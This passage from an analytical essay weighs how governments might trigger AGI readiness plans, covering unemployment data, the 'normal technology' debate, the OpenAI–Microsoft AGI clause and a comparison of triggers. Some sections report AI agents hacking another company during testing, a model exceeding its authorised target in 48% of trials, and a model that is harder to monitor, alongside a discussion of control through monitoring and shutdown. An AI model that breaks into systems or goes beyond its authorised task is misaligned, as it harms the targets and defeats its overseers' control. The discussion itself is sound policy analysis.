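| OpenAI | Wealth fund, trials of a four-day week | A safety net that expands automatically |
| Korinek and Lockwood | Research on new taxes | Consumption taxes as AI displaces labour, then taxes on AGI systems |
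| Mills | An index of job disruption | A tax on corporate equity when the index signals mass job loss |

The automatic safety net was among the proposals in *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (The Next Web, 2026). The last row comes from *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* (2025), in which Mills wants legislators to agree on the tax before anyone knows whether it will be needed. Such early agreement is the main attraction of an economic trigger, because a company that expects AI to create jobs can accept a tax that applies only if AI destroys them.

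Anthropic chose the unemployment rate because it is widely understood and governments measure it regularly. It works well as a trigger for unemployment benefits, since people who lose their jobs need money whatever the cause. But it is a poor trigger for rules on the pace of AI adoption, because it can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. US unemployment reached 10% in October 2009 because of a financial crisis, and slowing the spread of software would not have helped.

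The top tier is also vague. US unemployment was almost 15% in April 2020 and about 25% in 1933, a difference of roughly 17 million people in today's workforce.

A bigger problem is that unemployment may rise too late to serve as a trigger. In November 2026, Imas announced research with Andrew Koh and Shane Legg which suggests that AI will probably affect wages before employment. If a million paralegals each accepted a 30% pay cut to keep their jobs, the unemployment rate would not change. Anthropic recognises this danger and wants governments to watch wages, underemployment, workforce participation and the labour share as well, but it sets no trigger levels for them. A wage trigger should be part of the plan, even if economists would argue over the right level. A negative income tax would partly avoid the problem, because it responds to each person's earnings.

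### What the labour data of late 2026 can show

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). That is below Anthropic's lowest tier. About ten million more people would have to be out of work for the rate to reach 10%. The reported loss of 6,000 jobs is too small to distinguish from zero in a survey of this kind.

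Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Fortune reported in December. This is about 5,000 a month, while US employers typically lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. Goldman also estimated that construction work tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend. However, few laid-off copywriters can become electricians, and many of the construction jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

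The count of layoffs attributed to AI could be too high or too low. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is replacing staff with AI. Another may use AI to do the work of people who retire, and never announce a layoff. The count also excludes graduates whom nobody hired. Anthropic cites US evidence that employment has grown more slowly among entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

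A low unemployment rate can also hide job losses, because it covers only people who are working or looking for work. Suppose 96 out of 100 people have jobs and the other 4 are looking. If two of the 96 lose their jobs and give up looking, the rate rises only from 4% to 4.1%, although 2% of the jobs have gone.

Even with these gaps, the figures are good evidence that AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States by November 2026. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of AGI, because they reflect only the models employers had and how quickly they adopted them. Some economists expect adoption to stay slow for decades. An AI that can do nine-tenths of a job may make the person who does the rest more productive and better paid. If a later model can do the last tenth, the employer may no longer need that person, and no one could have predicted this from the earlier pay rises.

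## The view that AGI is the wrong thing to plan for

The best-known case against planning for AGI depends heavily on the premise that AI will be adopted slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made this case in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Their examples of "normal" technologies are electricity and the internet, so the term doesn't mean they think AI is a fad. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species that may outgrow human control, and they want governments to handle it like any other powerful general-purpose technology.

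Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What a model can do is different from what people use it for.
2. Use spreads over decades, because products, habits, organisations and laws change slowly.
3. During those decades, people can decide how much power to give AI, however able it becomes.
4. Governments should therefore make society better at withstanding harm from AI, and not organise their plans around a threshold called AGI.

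Kapoor and Narayanan call their thesis "a very weak claim" in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025). Many people would readily accept the first two steps of their argument, but the conclusion is a much stronger claim. If it is right, much of the planning for AGI has the wrong target.

*AGI is not a milestone*, from May 2025, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a sensible goal because a nuclear explosion was unmistakable and the bomb changed the world at once. The paper argues that AGI has neither property. People can't agree on what would count as AGI, and nothing in particular would happen on the day a company announced it, so a labour ministry would have no new reason to act. The company might still gain a lot from the announcement, since part of its market value may depend on having promised AGI.

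Narayanan (2026) goes further in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026. He agrees in one sense with people who say that AGI is already here. He thinks existing models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without improving, as people gradually remove the obstacles to using them. On that reading, a government that is waiting for AGI before starting its plan is already late.

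### From a capable model to a changed economy

Suppose a company trains a model that reads X-rays as well as a good radiologist. Another company has to build it into a product that works with hospital records. Radiologists have to learn when to trust it, and then the hospital, insurers and regulator have to settle who is liable for a missed tumour. A better model speeds up only the beginning of this process. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the known drawbacks of the delay.

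Reliability is one of the obstacles. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Most benchmarks would give the same 70% score to two agents that an employer would have to use differently. One handles seven of a firm's ten kinds of invoice perfectly and always fails on the other three, so the firm can give it the seven. The other fails at random on 30% of all invoices, so somebody has to check every one.

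The longest reply came from Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, he disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, beginning with slow adoption. He rejects the idea that safety worries will hold people back from using AI for decades. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that their opponents confuse access with use. Hundreds of millions of people can get a new ability the day it comes out, but nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day. Narayanan makes a similar point about work in slides for a World Bank conference. About 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

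Those figures are old for this subject, but low US unemployment in late 2026 still favours the sceptics. The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger of AI, accepts that the economy so far looks much as it would if AI were a normal technology. Narayanan says that AI almost matched human translators nearly a decade ago and that their employment has stayed roughly stable.

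Programming is the hardest case for the sceptics, because AI quickly took over most of the leading developers' coding. Narayanan replies that writing code was only about a third of a software engineer's job. The rest is deciding what to build, and testing, installing and taking responsibility for the result. By his figure, making coding ten times faster would only cut 100 hours of work to about 70. He may be right about the jobs, but the example also shows that a profession can change its methods in a few years when the tools are good enough and there are no regulators.

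*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this puts AI in the same class as earlier technologies. The objection is sound because an epidemic that doubles every month also looks harmless at first, and the 2026 figures aren't enough to distinguish a slow process from the early part of a fast one.

### Who decides how much power AI has

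Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about safety is largely separate from their argument about jobs. They distinguish a system's capability, or how well it solves a given task, from its power, or its ability to change the world around it. For example, a bank could let a model make payments or use the same model only to recommend them. They think businesses will have strong reasons not to let AI act without oversight, and they want regulation to strengthen those reasons where necessary.

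They therefore trust control more than alignment. Control means using permissions, monitoring and the ability to switch a model off to limit what it can do, even if it doesn't pursue what its developers intend. They wrote in 2025 that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Alexander disputes that control alone is enough.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company while they were still being tested. This counts against the sceptics here, because Kapoor and Narayanan had written that risks arise when people deploy AI, "not when it is developed". Nobody had decided to give the agents power over the other company's computers either, but they gained it through their skill at hacking. The distinction between capability and power is useful for most abilities, but a model that can break into computers can use that capability to gain power.

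OpenAI is to blame for building an insecure test environment, and people can build better ones, as a defender could point out. But control then becomes a contest between the engineers who secure these environments and ever more capable models that look for gaps. Business incentives also offer less protection inside a laboratory than outside it. A bank that let an unreliable agent move its customers' money would soon lose those customers, whereas a developer has to give its agents dangerous tasks to find out what they can do.

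Narayanan's stronger argument is about the longer run. Some safety researchers ask how to align future AI systems that own companies and hire and fire people. He thinks that future would be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy even if the systems were perfectly aligned, so governments should prevent it instead of trying to make it safe. A legislature could act on this now without predicting when AGI will arrive, for instance by requiring every company to have a human owner and a human director.

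### AI that does AI research

Planners worry most about recursive self-improvement. Narayanan takes it seriously but separates it from three outcomes that people expect to follow: humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argues that none of the four guarantees any of the others. A laboratory's AI might design a promising cancer drug in an afternoon, but testing a drug can take thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. No amount of intelligence could forecast the exact weather a year ahead, because tiny errors in the starting data grow too quickly.

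He also points out that the term covers very different achievements. At one end, a program tries thousands of small changes to a model's design and keeps the ones that help, a method researchers have used for years. At the other, AI replaces the creativity and judgement of hundreds of thousands of researchers. He expects AI to make most progress on things a computer can check, such as a model's speed, and less on choosing what is worth doing. To test this, his team gives agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem that people have solved but not yet published. The people who solved it then judge the agents' work.

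The sceptics have been fair about evidence against their view. In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. They found that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the records of the run. They still counted the run as part of the mounting evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

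Amodei has an interest in saying, as he did in September, that models are speeding up the work on their successors, but he can also see what happens inside one of the laboratories. How much faster research can go depends on how much of it AI takes over. If AI did a share *f* of the work instantly, and people did the rest at their old pace, the speed-up would be

1 / (1 − *f*)

If AI automated a third of the work, research would go 1.5 times as fast. OpenAI's test for its Critical threshold is a fivefold speed-up. Without more staff or chips, that would require AI to take over at least 80% of the work, including much of the judgement that Narayanan thinks is hard to automate. A sustained fivefold speed-up under those conditions would therefore be strong evidence against his view.

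Even then he could say that hospitals and courts would change no faster. But the sceptics don't rely on that argument alone. Narayanan says the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as self-improvement, and the 2025 guide says the whole thesis may be wrong, especially if self-improvement succeeds. This is a candid and large concession, because many planners are preparing for that discontinuity. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that they describe the median outcome and have not tried to attach probabilities to it. But it can make sense to prepare for other outcomes too, as most homeowners do when they insure against fire.

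### Resilience instead of restrictions

In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, a May 2026 essay for the Knight Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that slow adoption offers no protection against criminals, who can try new tools without institutional approval. To deal with misuse, they propose building resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They would pay security experts to find weaknesses in other systems as well as tech companies' products, use AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, and screen orders for synthetic biology more carefully.

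Kapoor and Narayanan wrote the essay in reply to Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers may justify "extraordinary" rules that keep companies from selling some products. They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on expected harm instead of demonstrated harm, burdens people not responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. By these criteria, a law that let an agency block a dangerous model would have the first two features but not the third. Voluntary testing before release would be a mild measure, and they think it could give defenders time to prepare.

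Their main objection to restrictions is that they would delay the spread of dangerous abilities only briefly. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to make and fairly easy to guard. The methods for building AI are widely known, and the essay estimates that publicly available models are only months behind the best. To keep a dangerous ability out of circulation for longer, a government would have to control downloadable models and perhaps researchers' movements, then repeat the effort for the next technology. The United States once tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

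Kapoor and Narayanan also cite an encouraging precedent. Automated tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more than attackers, partly because they had better access to their own systems. Thompson replies that AI differs from earlier technologies because it acquires dangerous abilities that even its developers did not foresee. A hospital can prepare for a better version of a known attack much more easily than for a kind of attack nobody has thought of.

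The case for resilience is weakest politically, as its supporters admit. Resilience needs money from legislators, cooperation between agencies and help for thousands of local bodies, and Kapoor and Narayanan describe the US government as bad at this. Blocking a model, by contrast, needs only one official with the authority. A few months' delay may achieve little by itself, but it could greatly help a power company that used the time to repair its network. Most of the planners who want restrictions also want the repairs, so the dispute is over what to do while the repairs are behind schedule.

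The sceptics' view also weakens the case for a race between the United States and China. If the benefits of AI come from decades of adoption, a lead of a few months is nearly worthless, and neither country has much reason to hurry or to sabotage the other. But Kapoor and Narayanan's analysis leaves out military AI, where a short lead could matter more because an army can adopt a new weapon faster than an economy can reorganise around a new technology.

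### AGI as a goal for researchers

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, make a different complaint. They think the pursuit of AGI damages research whether or not anyone achieves it, and they describe six "traps" that it makes worse:

- **Illusion of consensus.** Researchers who use the same word appear to share a goal when they don't.
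- **Supercharging bad science.** A vague goal makes for vague hypotheses and poor tests.
- **Presuming value-neutrality.** People treat the choice of goal as a technical matter, although it involves political and moral choices.
- **Goal lottery.** Fashion, funding and luck decide which goals win, not their merits.
- **Generality debt.** The promise of a system that can do everything lets engineers put off deciding what it is for.
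- **Normalised exclusion.** The field shuts out people and disciplines that could have helped to choose its goals.

A hospital's infection problem illustrates the fifth. A team working on it has to decide which patients to monitor, which errors matter most and how nurses will use the result, while a team building AGI can postpone such decisions. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend several specific goals instead of a single one, room for different approaches, and more influence for other disciplines and the communities that AI affects. If researchers do want a common goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is attractive but almost as vague as AGI.

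This is good advice for a university department or a public funding agency. It is less useful to a government preparing for AGI, because the richest laboratories will probably keep pursuing AGI whatever the rest of the field does. A government that agreed with the whole paper would still need a plan for what those laboratories build.

### The charge that AGI talk serves the companies

Some critics think talk about AGI is a means of gaining power. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) writes that technology's "prophets" present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. If the public believes both, the companies that create the danger also get to manage it. In *Who Owns the Machines?*, software engineer Duncan (2026) accuses a handful of companies of using fear to lock everyone else out of the technology. He worries about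 cheap AI-assisted hacking of fragile infrastructure rather than a rogue superintelligence.

A related worry is that a hypothetical disaster will draw attention away from harm that people already suffer. In the online journal Jotwell, a legal scholar reviewing Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argues that their case against acting early on AGI does not extend to laws on misinformation, deepfakes, lost jobs or environmental damage, and that calling AI "normal" should not become an excuse for leaving it unregulated. The writer Audrey Watters goes further, rejecting the label in the title of her November talk to a California State University series, *Refusing "Normal Technology"*.

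The companies do have an interest, which is a reason to check their claims and to be careful about rules they helped to write, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. A company that wants to avoid regulation also benefits if people believe that AI needs no drastic measures, so suspicion of motives could equally count against the sceptics' view, even if the sceptics are independent. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, warns against dismissing the belief that superintelligence is near as the work of charlatans, because some pioneers of AI and some people with impressive forecasting records take it seriously. Few of the people at the AI Futures Project who want to delay superintelligence until 2040 could hope to profit from the delay.

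The charge of distraction is strongest when the two agendas compete for the same money or parliamentary time, which they often don't. Repairing the software that runs a water company, for example, would protect it from both Duncan's cheap hackers and an escaped model. But other measures, such as a law against deepfakes or a treaty on superintelligence, serve only one agenda, so a legislature still needs to find time for both.

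### What sceptics and planners both support

Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency, audits and legal protection for independent safety researchers as measures that both camps want, and complain that the federal government has acted on none of them. They have also worked with the *AI 2027* team on a joint statement of where they agree. Both sides want better measurement of what AI is doing now. Although they don't consider AGI a milestone, Kapoor and Narayanan also want early warning of self-improvement, and planned to turn their agent leaderboard into a system that reports when agents cross thresholds for transforming a particular field.

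By late 2026 the sceptics were asking for large-scale preparations. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a non-profit research organisation that will study the prospects of self-improvement, the pace of adoption and the bottlenecks that slow it. They say adapting to advanced AI will take "dramatic institutional change", and they want resilience at the centre of a broad set of defences that includes alignment. A government could include much of this unchanged in an AGI readiness plan.

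Kapoor and Narayanan still disagree with many planners about powers to stop AI. Microsoft and Anthropic want officials to be able to block a model, and Plan A calls for an international halt to the race. Kapoor and Narayanan think such powers would keep growing and would do more harm than good if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They also decline to plan for a world much beyond the one they describe, because people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could not have prepared for electricity. This leaves a gap in their position, because if their early-warning system detected that AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, the people who built it would have good evidence that the framework no longer applied but no agreed plan for what to do next.

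## Can AGI, or anything else, serve as a trigger?

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AGI is not a milestone raises a practical problem even for people who expect AGI soon. Something has to set a plan in motion, and AGI may be too vague for that. The objection can be put as an argument:

1. A plan needs a trigger, and the people it binds must be able to agree on whether the trigger has occurred.
2. There is no test for AGI that they would all accept.
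3. So a plan that waits for AGI cannot start.

Suppose a law gave inspectors access to every AI laboratory "once AGI exists". A laboratory's lawyers would ask which of its systems was AGI, and by whose definition. They could keep the question in court for years, because both sides would easily find expert witnesses to support them.

OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract with this weakness, and billions of dollars depended on it.

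### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). The only public definition of AGI was in OpenAI's charter, which referred to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. No accountant or judge could have applied that definition with confidence.

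In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed in 2023 to define AGI in terms of profit. OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total.

This is a strange definition of intelligence but a fairly reasonable attempt at a trigger, because profits can be measured. However, it referred to the *ability* to generate profits, so someone would still have had to forecast them, and the two companies would have wanted different answers. The definition also had little to do with danger. A company might earn $100 billion from advertisements beside a mediocre chatbot, while a model that could take over computer networks might earn nothing because its developer was afraid to sell it.

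In October 2025, the companies added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement did not name the experts or give them a definition to apply. On 27 February 2026, the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process were unchanged. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI announced new terms in which AGI had no role (OpenAI, 2026).

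| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's rights are exclusive | Until AGI | No longer |
| Microsoft can use OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |

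The revenue payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison and The Verge both took to mean that the clause was dead.

The companies may have had other reasons for the change. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through other cloud companies, and both said they wanted certainty. The panel never had a case to decide, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. Still, two companies with excellent lawyers had almost seven years to make AGI work as a trigger and then preferred fixed dates, which is good evidence against using AGI as a trigger between parties who gain from opposite answers. OpenAI would have had a reason to declare AGI early and stop paying Microsoft, which would have had a reason to doubt the declaration.

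On 3 September 2026, a little over four months after the clause ended, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached and was a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. It is suspicious that Brockman found the term easier to use once it no longer had contractual consequences, although Astra was also a much better model than its predecessors.

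### The promise to assist a rival

OpenAI's charter contains a more ingenious trigger. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, the company promises to stop competing with that project and start assisting it, to avoid a race that leaves too little time for safety. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but it gives the example of a rival that is more likely than not to succeed within two years.

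A trigger based on odds can take effect before AGI exists, when a truce would do the most good. But it requires more judgements than a trigger based on arrival, because somebody has to decide what would count as success, whether the rival cares enough about safety, and how likely the rival is to succeed. If three forecasters at OpenAI put a rival's chances at 40%, 55% and 70%, the median would be only five percentage points above the one-half threshold, but the company would have to stop competing. It would have a strong incentive to seek a fourth, lower forecast.

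By late 2026, an outsider could argue that the condition had been met, since Anthropic was at least level with OpenAI, talked often about safety, and expected extremely powerful AI soon. OpenAI kept competing, and could answer that Anthropic was not close to AGI or not safety-conscious enough. If Brockman is right that AGI is already here, OpenAI could also say that it got there first, so the promise no longer applies to anyone. The promise is compatible with so many kinds of behaviour that it gives outsiders little to rely on.

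Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, considers the promise to have survived the restructuring along with the rest of the charter. But *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published the day before the AGI clause ended, does not repeat it. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That may be the same idea, but without any odds or time limit.

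### Has AGI already arrived?

People do not agree on whether the AI of late 2026 is AGI. If they did, the second premise would be false. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, said flatly that AGI had arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks it arrived years ago. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that intelligence and generality are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were barely articulate, but people could ask them to do almost anything, which made them general.

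Others who have worked on AGI for decades disagree. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, finds that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and lacks a creative spark. Sam Altman called AGI an extremely ill-defined term shortly before his own company's launch, according to the Chinese article *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would it take for AGI to have really arrived?") (吴, 2026).

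These people have mostly seen the same results. Much of the excitement comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model must work out the goal and rules of an unfamiliar environment without instructions. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. But ARC Prize, which runs the test, does not claim that Astra is AGI, and warns that even a perfect score would not prove it.

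Results differ on paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on freelance projects that people had been paid to do, and measured how often the agents' work was at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In the same comparison, Astra, the model that Brockman and Huang linked to AGI, scored about 21%.

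*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. Most of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. Small error rates add up over many steps. An assistant that gets each step right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will complete a 20-step job without a mistake only about 54% of the time.

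Kelly and colleagues chose questions that a model would be surprising to fail, so their exam is designed to find weak spots and gives little evidence of average ability. But weak spots matter when the claim is that a system is general. They contrast these failures with AI's recent successes, including a reported formalisation of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, in the proof checker Lean. Few people with the skill to do that would make a mistake as simple as miscounting the mugs.

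The definitions used by OpenAI, RAND Europe and Google DeepMind give three different answers:

- **OpenAI's charter: no.** Even the best agent falls short of professionals on most of the freelance projects, and the charter would require it to beat them, in physical work as well.
- **RAND Europe: not yet, but close.** AI would have to match people at most useful cognitive work. On the Remote Labor Index "most" would mean more than 50%, which the best agent would pass in about three months if it kept up the average pace of the past year. But freelance projects come with a written brief and a clear end, and much office work has neither.
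- **Google DeepMind's grid: arguably yes.** "Competent AGI" only has to match the median skilled adult. The results in mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3 fit that description well. The freelance projects and the coffee mugs fit it badly.

Testers also have to decide which system they are testing. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that let it keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. 吴 argues, sensibly, that the higher score is not cheating, because nobody uses a model without memory and tools. But that score measures a whole system, while 62.7% is closer to the ability of the model alone. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) makes a related point about OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. A stronger, unreleased model found the argument, and Astra only helped to formalise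 and check it. If AGI means one system that can do everything, it is unfair to combine the achievements of several systems.

Two companies could pick a test and write it into a contract. For example, Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI hype, and Miles Brundage, who once led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, proposed ten very different tasks and would count success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Such a test might not settle a real case, though, because people often change their minds about what a test proves once a machine passes it. The AGI Society concludes that no test is generally accepted, so the second premise is correct for now. More data may not change this, because people already disagree about which data count.

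Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but that it "hasn't played out like that at all" (*An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*).

### An agreed judge can replace an agreed test

The first premise is too strong. Societies often act on vague concepts by agreeing on who will decide when they apply. In the United States, a committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research determines when recessions begin. It weighs several statistics without a fixed formula, and most people accept its decisions. The OpenAI–Microsoft panel could have worked much the same way.

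The committee is also slow. It announced in December 2008, more than two months after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, that a recession had begun in December 2007. Inspectors at an AI laboratory couldn't wait a year for a careful verdict, as historians can. A panel on AGI would have to decide quickly, with incomplete evidence, while companies with billions at stake lobbied its members.

A judge isn't necessary when only one party has to act. A school can stop setting essays as homework whenever its head teacher thinks AI has made them pointless. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) calls Astra "proto-AGI" and argues that the exact label may matter less for education than people think, because AI can undermine the assumptions behind schooling before it meets everyone's definition of AGI.

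The conclusion also applies to fewer plans than it seems to. Neither the companies' capability thresholds nor the Pentagon's steering committee has to wait for AGI. The argument does undermine the charter's promise and the bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence. The bill's definition of superintelligence is so close to AGI that anyone who agrees with Brockman could think it covers Astra. Vagueness could therefore make a plan start too early as well as too late, for example if a prosecutor decided that much of the industry was already breaking the law.

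### Eight triggers compared

A good trigger is easy to observe, hard to manipulate, and comes early enough to act on. It should also closely track the danger, and someone the parties accept should decide whether it has been met. The ratings below are judgements, not measurements.

| Trigger | Can people observe it? | Does it come early? | Does it track the danger? | Is it hard to game? | Is there an agreed judge? |
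|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of AGI | Yes | Whenever it suits the speaker | Poorly | No | No |
| Capability threshold | Partly, through tests | Yes, if testing starts before internal use | Well, for the abilities on the list | Only partly | Usually just the developer |
| Compute threshold | Yes, with access to records | Yes, even before training | Roughly, and less well each year | Only partly | Yes, if a law sets the number |
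| Official classification | Only if officials publish it | If officials see the model before release | As well as their tests do | Fairly, but open to political pressure | Yes |
| Incident | Often, unless someone hides it | No | Very well, for that kind of harm | Fairly | Sometimes |
| Economic indicator | Yes | No | Well for lost income, badly for misuse | Yes | Yes, the statistics office |
| Forecast | Yes, if published | Yes | Depends on the forecaster | No | No |
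| Fixed date | Yes | If people choose it well | Not at all | Yes | None needed |

Astra's release allowed an unusually direct comparison of the first two. Brockman's remark about AGI obliged nobody to do anything. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the American review of the model was voluntary and that Europe had no check before release. But Astra was also the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning it might find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step help. Fried reports that this possibility slowed the release while OpenAI did more safety testing, and that the company restricted the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

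The narrow capability threshold led to a delay and a restriction, whereas the broader term "AGI" led only to headlines. This is strong evidence that capability thresholds can work as triggers. It is weaker evidence that they will work when a company would rather ignore them, because OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, decided that Astra had reached it and chose how to respond.

A compute threshold can apply before anyone has trained the model, which no test of ability can do. The October 2025 agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property before OpenAI had declared AGI, its models would be subject to a compute threshold. The lawyers evidently saw that they could not use AGI itself to define the threshold. However, compute is only a rough guide to ability. Better algorithms weaken the threshold every year, and Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose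 by 37 points without additional training, just because it could keep its notes.

Official classification solves the problem of who decides if the officials are competent and independent. The National Security Agency can already classify models as "covered", but outsiders can't check its classifications because the benchmark is secret. An agency might also delay a classification that would hurt a national champion, or rush one that would hurt a company the president dislikes.

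Incidents are the most persuasive triggers. The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents led to a bill in Congress within days, after years of warnings had achieved much less. But a plan triggered by an incident starts only after the damage is done, which is too late if the first catastrophe is unrecoverable. Smaller incidents can at least lead to better tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company used the attack to design an evaluation of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Developers could use such a test as a trigger for later models. Astra's result is encouraging, but it is less reassuring than it looks because OpenAI also found the model harder to monitor.

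Trusted bodies measure unemployment and other economic indicators, but these respond late and don't cover a model that only a laboratory uses. Forecasts are available early, but they differ enough that anyone who dislikes one can usually cite another. Unlike a declaration of AGI, a fixed date is unambiguous, but it carries no information about AI. It is best suited to reviews and to contracts like the one between OpenAI and Microsoft, where the parties care more about certainty than about what AI can do.

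### Several rough triggers instead of one exact one

No trigger in the table does well on everything, but a plan can use more than one. Suppose a government has three independent triggers, each with a 60% chance of going off in time if a danger develops and a 10% chance of going off by mistake in a year without danger. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them.

| When the plan starts | Chance that it starts in time if the danger is real | Chance that it starts by mistake |
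|---|---|---|
| One particular trigger goes off | 60% | 10% |
| Any of the three goes off | 94% | 27% |
| At least two go off | 65% | 3% |

The middle row comes from 1 − 0.4³ for real dangers and 1 − 0.9³ for mistakes. Acting when any one trigger goes off works very well for cheap measures that officials can easily reverse, such as extra tests or an emergency meeting with the developer, because a false alarm every four years or so would be tolerable. For a measure like shutting down a country's largest data centres, the government should probably wait for two triggers. It would then make far fewer mistakes but still miss about a third of the real dangers. No way of combining these three triggers would completely remove the trade-off between mistakes and missed dangers.

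The October 2025 agreement used the first kind of rule for research methods. Microsoft's rights to them would have ended when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. The rights would therefore have ended by that date even if the panel never agreed.

The calculation assumes that the triggers fail independently, but they might not. A capability threshold, an official classification and a published forecast could all rely on the same test results from the same developer. If the developer tested badly, all three would fail, and the 94% would drop to about 60%. A government would do better to combine sources that no single company controls, such as electricity and chip records, tests by an outside laboratory, and reports from the victims of attacks.

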